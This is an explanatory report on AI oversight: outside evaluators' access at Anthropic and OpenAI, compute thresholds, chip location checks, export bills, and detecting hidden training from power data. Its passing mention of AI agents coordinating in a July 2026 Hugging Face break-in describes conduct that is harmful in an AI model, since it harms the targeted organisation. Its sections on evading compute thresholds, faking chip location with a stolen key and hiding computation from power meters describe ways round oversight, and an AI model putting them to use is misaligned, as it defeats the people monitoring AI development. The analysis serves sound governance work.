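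A company that chooses its examiners may prefer lenient ones, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. METR's record offers some reassurance. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on AI systems automating research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and considered the survey little evidence of the overall level of risk. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access in October. But this is one evaluator and one company, and METR is unusually well known, so dropping it would attract more attention than dropping a smaller group.

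METR has little financial reason to please Anthropic. It takes no money from AI companies, and its funders include individuals, philanthropic organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

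Two of the commercial evaluators are less clearly independent of Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Faculty, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, Tom's Hardware reports. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic in that sense, but it has a strong interest in the relationship going well.

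OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but it is weak support for telling the public that the models have been independently checked.

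*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends a non-profit body that would oversee auditors using government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation, and it calls for an urgent search for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The recommendations come partly from people at METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have direct experience of the difficulties and whose organisations would gain from more demand for audits.

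### Small teams and large companies

METR's six people at Anthropic have far more material than they can read, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that they can audit a frontier company at all. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank examiners who work inside banks. But Krell argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with reports and test results while some things go unreviewed. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but can't say much about the rest. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article and hoped that such access would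 become standard.

The Hugging Face investigation is the best evidence for Krell's concern. Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. Better analysis tools would help a small team, but the team would also have to check the tools.

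The three-week exercises at both companies showed that one person can be enough to find a flaw. A small team's discovery can be fully convincing, but its failure to find anything is less informative because the problem may be in material that nobody opened. What evaluators find therefore deserves more weight in the coming reports than what they don't.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, rather than what evaluators receive, as Charnock and colleagues' levels do. At AAL-1, the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant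 deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

By this measure, METR's position at Anthropic appears to be a step towards AAL-2, since the team can examine incidents and company practices as well as models. OpenAI's agreements allow close scrutiny in a few areas, but thezvi points out that none of them includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Brundage and colleagues argue that such checks matter because a model that a company never releases can still cause harm, through poor security or a bad internal decision, and no test of a released model would reveal it. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A team that stays in place can revise its conclusions when this happens, unlike one that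 leaves after six weeks.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed really able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

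Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing its safety claims. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

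That is a reasonable defence of the programme, but not of the claim that it fulfils the pledge, since an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given Altman's public commitment. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, as does Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company. But their main objection is consistent with the terms that OpenAI and its evaluators have published.

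The dismissals may affect what employees tell evaluators. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi suggests that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking freely. Evaluators can request a document only after learning that it exists, and Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

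OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce expects broader and deeper access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, but the two have not finalised the details.

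## How rules count computing power and locate chips

Governments can also regulate AI through the chips that train it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which makes it harder to hide than most things a software company does. Before a government can limit or monitor such training, it has to decide what amount of computation matters and find out where the chips are.

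Existing rules measure the computing power used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, though it may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law on frontier models later that year.

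### Two ways to estimate training computation

Someone who knows the size of the model and of its training text can use the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process a token, the chips multiply by each weight once and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Computing the gradients takes about four more.

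This formula works for a standard dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, and then N should include only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion weights, used 37 billion of them on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights by mistake would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

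The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below that of the rescinded US order. The company would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and would need about 290 days to reach the US one.

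An outsider may learn the number of chips and the dates but usually has to guess the utilisation. If utilisation were below about 13 per cent, the model would stay below the EU's threshold after the same 90 days. The peak speed is also ambiguous, because many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers.

An inspector can use each method to check the other. DeepSeek said that the main training of V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, the chips could have performed at most roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, so the 3.3 × 10²⁴ from the first formula implies a utilisation of about a third. DeepSeek did much of the work in lower-precision arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed and so implies a utilisation of about a sixth. Both figures are believable, but all the inputs came from DeepSeek, so the check shows only that its claims are consistent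 with each other.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders may be able to learn something about the chips used to train it. Training begins with pseudo-random weights, which the chips generate in parallel, and the resulting pattern depends on how many processing units each chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that a group called UnemploymentLabs recreated this step on different chips and found that the patterns in several Chinese models matched those from Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. The group also estimated roughly how many chips each developer had used. It could not tell where the chips were, and calculating the total computation would also require knowing how long they ran.

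### What the count leaves open

Both formulas are easiest to apply to a single long training run by one developer. But today, much of what makes a model capable happens before or after that run, or on someone else's chips.

If a company downloads an open model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to fine-tune it, the finished model has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither the company nor the original developer has used that much itself. A recital in the AI Act says that the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). An accounting rule then has to specify how to divide the computing power used to generate synthetic data when a developer trains five models on the same text.

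Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, makes the small model appear to have needed little computation to train. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its reasoning model R1, to fine-tune smaller open models. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a model of 32 billion weights would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, but most of the computation behind the model's improvement had gone into R1. DeepSeek reported that this model did better on reasoning tests than one of the same size it had trained with reinforcement learning instead.

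Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The model writes answers, which takes about two operations per weight for each token, and then trains on some of them, which takes about six. If it writes ten answers for every one it trains on, a developer who counted only the operations used to update the weights would leave out 20 of every 26, or about three-quarters of the computation.

The rules do not count inference after release, and *Beyond Training* finds that none of the EU, US and UK regimes it lists attaches an obligation to it. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, the paper names four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or spend more computation when the model answers. To illustrate the last, the paper suggests that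 an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The paper does not measure this trade-off, which probably varies a great deal between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

A developer can also split a run across several cloud companies. If four of them each hosted a quarter of the 90-day run described above, each would see about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. The developer would still have to declare the total, but if it didn't, no cloud company could tell from its own records. Heim and colleagues, whom *Beyond Training* cites, propose that cloud companies keep records and verify customers on the government's behalf. To catch a split run, someone would have to combine those records and recognise that customers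 with different names were working for the same developer.

The US order of 2023 also required companies to report large clusters of chips, but it defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre with a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The 10,000 chips in the example reach only a tenth of that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They expect such evasion mainly if governments ban large runs, since a developer who is free to train openly will usually prefer a few big sites. The same threshold is therefore easier to enforce if it triggers a reporting requirement than if it triggers a ban.

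### Thresholds as a filter and as a proxy for risk

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it cheaply and early. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The threshold also means that most developers never have to deal with the regulator. At $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day training run in the example costs about $14 million to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than most university groups or small companies can spend on one model.

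The objection is that the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a worse one to how much harm it might cause. According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that the two do not always rise together. DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that compute is a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek built it from V3 with comparatively little further training and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. By DeepSeek's figures, this took well under half the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

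*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. It cites longer reasoning, software that gives models tools and memory, and compression that lets capable models run on consumer hardware. The paper is a review and does not measure how much each factor contributes. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a more concrete example of what a training-compute threshold misses. The AI agents involved coordinated with one another, and training compute does not show how many copies of a model someone will run together.

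Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. In their view, crossing a threshold means only that a regulator should look more closely. Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to combine thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a method for measuring and updating the EU's threshold but leave inference as an open problem.

That answers the objection for harmless models above the threshold, because including one by mistake leads only to an unnecessary evaluation, but not for dangerous models below it, which a regulator using only this filter would never examine. Lowering the threshold tenfold would catch some of them, but it would also bring in anyone with about $1.4 million to spend on chips at the price above. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it on other grounds. To designate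 such a model, though, the Commission has to learn about it in some other way.

### How a signal's delay limits where a chip can be

The hardware formula is of little use for enforcement if nobody knows where the chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, whose peak speed is about the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second used above. The median is enough for 66 clusters like the one in the example. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

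A location check can take advantage of the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The distance, d, can then be no more than

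d ≤ v × t / 2,

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds has spent at most 5 on each leg, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals through the air are about one and a half times as fast, and a verifier who suspected that the operator had a private radio link would have to allow 1,500.

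Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip were in Shenzhen, in southern China, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds through fibre. A correctly signed reply in 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. The check is much harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China.

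The measured time always overstates the distance, because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay. A chip 300 kilometres away may look as if it could be 1,000 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must lie within all their circles. The result is still far less precise than satellite positioning, but delay is harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). An operator can imitate satellite signals with a transmitter beside the chip, but interfering with a delay measurement can normally only make the reply later. IAPS, a think tank that supports stronger enforcement of export controls, judged delay-based checks the most promising of the methods it compared.

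### How a location check can fail

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that this limits the damage from tampering, because added delay widens the area where the chip might be and so attracts attention. That is true if slow replies are rare, but congested networks also cause them. An agency that received thousands of slow replies from honest customers would struggle to identify the smuggler. It would have to repeat the measurement, since one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, and then ask for other evidence about the chips that never replied quickly.

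The most serious attack is to steal the chip's private key. Anyone who extracts it can put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark. That computer will sign the random numbers promptly while the chip runs in another country. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem for remote location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware characteristics instead of by a key. In small tests, their method recognised the same chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. A national system would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, and at that scale even a small error rate would produce many false matches. It would also have to cope with operators who imitated another chip's fingerprint.

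A chip that is switched off cannot reply. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation. Smugglers can divert chips at that stage, and the only warning is then the absence of a reply, so the agency needs a deadline for each chip to report from its approved site.

### Inspections and registries

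Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start immediately if operators let them in, and could install cameras to check that the chips are not moved. Visits are expensive, so Avellar recommends them for high-risk exports. Staff could instead film a walk through the site while an auditor told them where to point the camera, but an operator might stage the scene or fake the video with AI. Avellar suggests using delay measurements first and sending inspectors if something looks wrong.

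Inspectors don't always have to count every chip if they have a registry, a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Suppose an operator should have 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random from the registry, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the operator cannot relabel other chips or bring the missing ones back for the day. For that reason Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to a bill that allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this objection is practical.

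A registry has to start with the factories, because nobody would notice if an unregistered chip went missing. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips. They also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. A registry started now would still leave out the chips that smugglers have already moved.

The US agency responsible for these checks, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that this would not be enough. Avellar therefore looks to exporters and accredited private auditors to carry out checks, though no accreditation system exists yet. Exporters also have a conflict of interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen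 Huang, said that Nvidia had counted all its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A count by someone with no interest in the sale would be more credible, even if the seller's count is accurate.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

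The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location check. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

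The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The committee's version gave the department up to a year and left it to choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals among the options. ZDNet Korea adds that a company's existing security practices could qualify and that the department could waive some requirements. Depending on the department's rules, the Act could therefore take full effect without any chip exchanging signals with a landmark server.

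The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) also cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, that location signals would be the cheapest option. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. The objection that the requirements are infeasible now looks weak, at least for chips whose owners do not attack the hardware.

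Critics also warn that the bill could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes this argument, and Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. The bill's supporters reply that it does not require any way to disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, quotes a clause against reading it as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The government could therefore discover that a chip was in China and still be unable to stop it running. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating.

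Several related bills deal with other parts of the problem:

- The AI Overwatch Act, also attached to the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Match Act, the third bill in the package, would tighten controls on the equipment used to make chips.
- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported.

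A licensing bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 set two thresholds for chip power, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. These thresholds apply to a single chip, unlike those in the AI Act and the 2023 order, so a buyer could still assemble a powerful cluster from many permitted chips.

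### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. In December 2025 the company described it as an optional service that customers install themselves to monitor the health of their chips, and said that the chips contained no hardware tracking technology. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites an Nvidia official who said that the software would estimate location from communication delays with the company's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Its published description explains the health readings and integrity checks in detail but not how the software establishes location, so outsiders have little basis for judging how accurate the locations are.

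On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It had previously required this only of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed what happens to customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

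The requirement affects companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler who has already obtained chips through a shell company has no reason to install the software. Nvidia also offers attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity and software, only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can collect readings from older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it cannot verify them in the same way. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend the service's attestation to Hopper chips.

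A Chinese company can also rent chips over the internet while they stay where they should be, such as in Malaysia. Fleet Intelligence would correctly report their location. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls this way. To enforce a restriction on remote use, officials have to know who is renting the chips. If the restriction covers only the training of advanced models, they also have to know what the chips are computing.

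## What can be told from outside a data centre

A verifier can often tell training from inference by measuring a chip's use of electricity and memory, without reading any data belonging to the operator who runs the chips. Researchers call this workload classification. It works quite well when the operator isn't hiding anything, but less well otherwise, and even a good classifier raises many false alarms if hidden training is rare.

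### Why training and inference leave different traces

In each step of a large training run, the chips compute gradients, exchange the results and update the weights. They draw a lot of power while computing and less while they wait for one another's results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Computing fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. All the chips do this together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

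A data centre's power use has no such rhythm when it is serving users, because requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the software adds requests to the chips' workload and removes them at every step. Reading a prompt takes a short burst of heavy computing, which draws more power than writing the reply. With many users at once, the fluctuations in power spread over many frequencies, and no single frequency stands out.

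A single chip shows the one-second cycle only faintly, because it has no other chips to wait for. But during training it still has to update the weights after computing the gradients, a step that inference doesn't have. Memory speed limits this update, so the arithmetic units are partly idle and the current dips.

Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard the extra energy as a constraint no operator can avoid. However, a verifier with only a meter doesn't know how many tokens the chips have processed, so high electricity use could mean training or a lot of inference. A snapshot of a chip's activity can also mislead. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 deliberately difficult cases that were not training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic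 was within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the signals over time.

### What cloud companies already record

The least intrusive evidence is the billing records that cloud companies keep, including which chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records and check customers for regulators, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

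A cloud company can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a customer would need at least 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the EU's threshold. The company can therefore rule out nearly all its customers without looking at what they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to set warnings at fractions of the regulatory threshold.

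A customer who passes the ceiling may be training a frontier model or running a popular chatbot. Cloud companies also have basic technical data, such as power draw and network traffic, that may distinguish the two. Ansari cites classifiers that used such data to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, when nobody was trying to hide it. Heim and colleagues say that determining finer details, such as what data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, requires access to the customer's code and data.

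Customer checks deal with customers who give false names. The cloud company would establish, as banks do, who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what it wants the computing power for. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, provided for identity checks on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers training frontier models.

Records and identity checks don't cover a company that uses its own chips instead of a cloud provider's. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. They want the rules to apply to a company's internal use as well, but a company's records of its own use are a form of self-reporting.

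Seferis and Fist, whom Rahman and Tajdari cite, argue that regulators could detect a training run split among several cloud companies. But this would work only if each company could recognise training on its own chips, even when the customer says it is something else.

### Power at the facility

Electricity companies already meter data centres, and infrared imaging can reveal the heat of an undeclared one. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection of this kind. But total consumption doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

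Kimpson and colleagues made a first estimate in October, using simulated data. Their program looks for the one-second cycle in readings from a single site-wide meter. Drift makes the cycle harder to detect. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested cable can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of simulated runs with a steady cycle, but only 59 per cent of those with a small drift and 23 per cent of those with a larger one.

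The program therefore follows the cycle as it moves, using a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how much the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score,

V = (1/N) · max [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency the path occupies in frame j, and L is the natural logarithm of the fluctuation at that frequency divided by the frame's median. A frequency that fluctuates 7.4 times as strongly as the median adds 2 to the sum, and moving to a neighbouring frequency costs 1. A strong cycle that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path can afford to follow it. Inference has peaks too, but they jump about, and the cost of chasing them keeps the score low. The program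 reports training if V exceeds about 0.91, a threshold that only 1 per cent of simulated data centres without a large training run passed.

At this false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even with the largest drift. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second smooths away a one-second cycle, which cut detection to 32 per cent in the simulation.

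The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with readings from a real data centre. They deliberately made its fluctuations large. Even so, the 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies to their simulated inference, and a real site's rate could be quite different.

The program also detects any regular cycle, whatever its cause. Servers that only read prompts can produce one under sustained load, and so can large batches of inference with no user waiting. Kimpson and colleagues also measured a slower cycle on a real chip, caused by the chip's own power management. A verifier could keep a list of such harmless cycles for each site. Some sites may also install batteries to smooth their demand for the grid's benefit, which would remove the cycle from the main meter's readings. The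 verifier would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Why a power meter can't count operations

The rules in force set limits in FLOP, so a verifier would also like to know how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could estimate the number of operations by dividing the total energy by the energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why this gives only a loose upper bound. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers.

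Suppose the verifier knows which operations the operator declared and that they really ran. The hidden operations can then number at most

[(r_high − r_low) × C + E] / r_hidden,

where C is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one of them might have used, E is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. For a common number format, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, and a hidden operation could cost as little as 0.51. If the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the first term allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or about 90 per cent of capacity. The second adds 26 per cent.

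The total of 116 per cent is an upper bound. It can exceed 100 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the chip performs less precise operations faster. The bound may be out of reach in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. With much more information and control, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, a verifier could reduce the bound to about 6 per cent.

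A power meter is much better at showing what kind of work a data centre is doing than how much. This matters if an agreement allows small training runs and bans large ones. The meter may show that a site is training a model, but the verifier would need other evidence to show that the training run exceeded the limit.

### Power at a single chip

A probe on a chip's power cable gives a much clearer signal than a meter for the whole building. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open models or was in one of 25 other conditions, including idling.

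A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified these recordings first as AI or other work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models absent from its training data, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common category. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent with readings 256 times less frequent, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

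The inference in this experiment was unusually uniform. The chip processed prompts in a continuous loop at the same batch size as in training, and generated no replies. This setup isolates the difference between training and inference, but a chip serving real users would produce a more varied signal. The recordings also came from only one chip.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records the current while the chip does the declared work. A program then learns what that work looks like in the recordings and flags everything else. The program needs no examples of AI training, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise a training run.

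Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 that was idle, running a small language model or training it. The program raised an alarm when three of five consecutive five-second windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but that work consisted of a single small model and an idle chip. A cloud company whose customers change their software every day would have to keep making new recordings, or each new customer program would set off an alarm.

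### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already provide measurements of their condition through standard management software. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these measurements once a second: processor and memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip or reveal the contents of the computation, though it may disclose something about the customer's business.

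The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to groups of eight data-centre chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest using 30 seconds of readings was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else as training.

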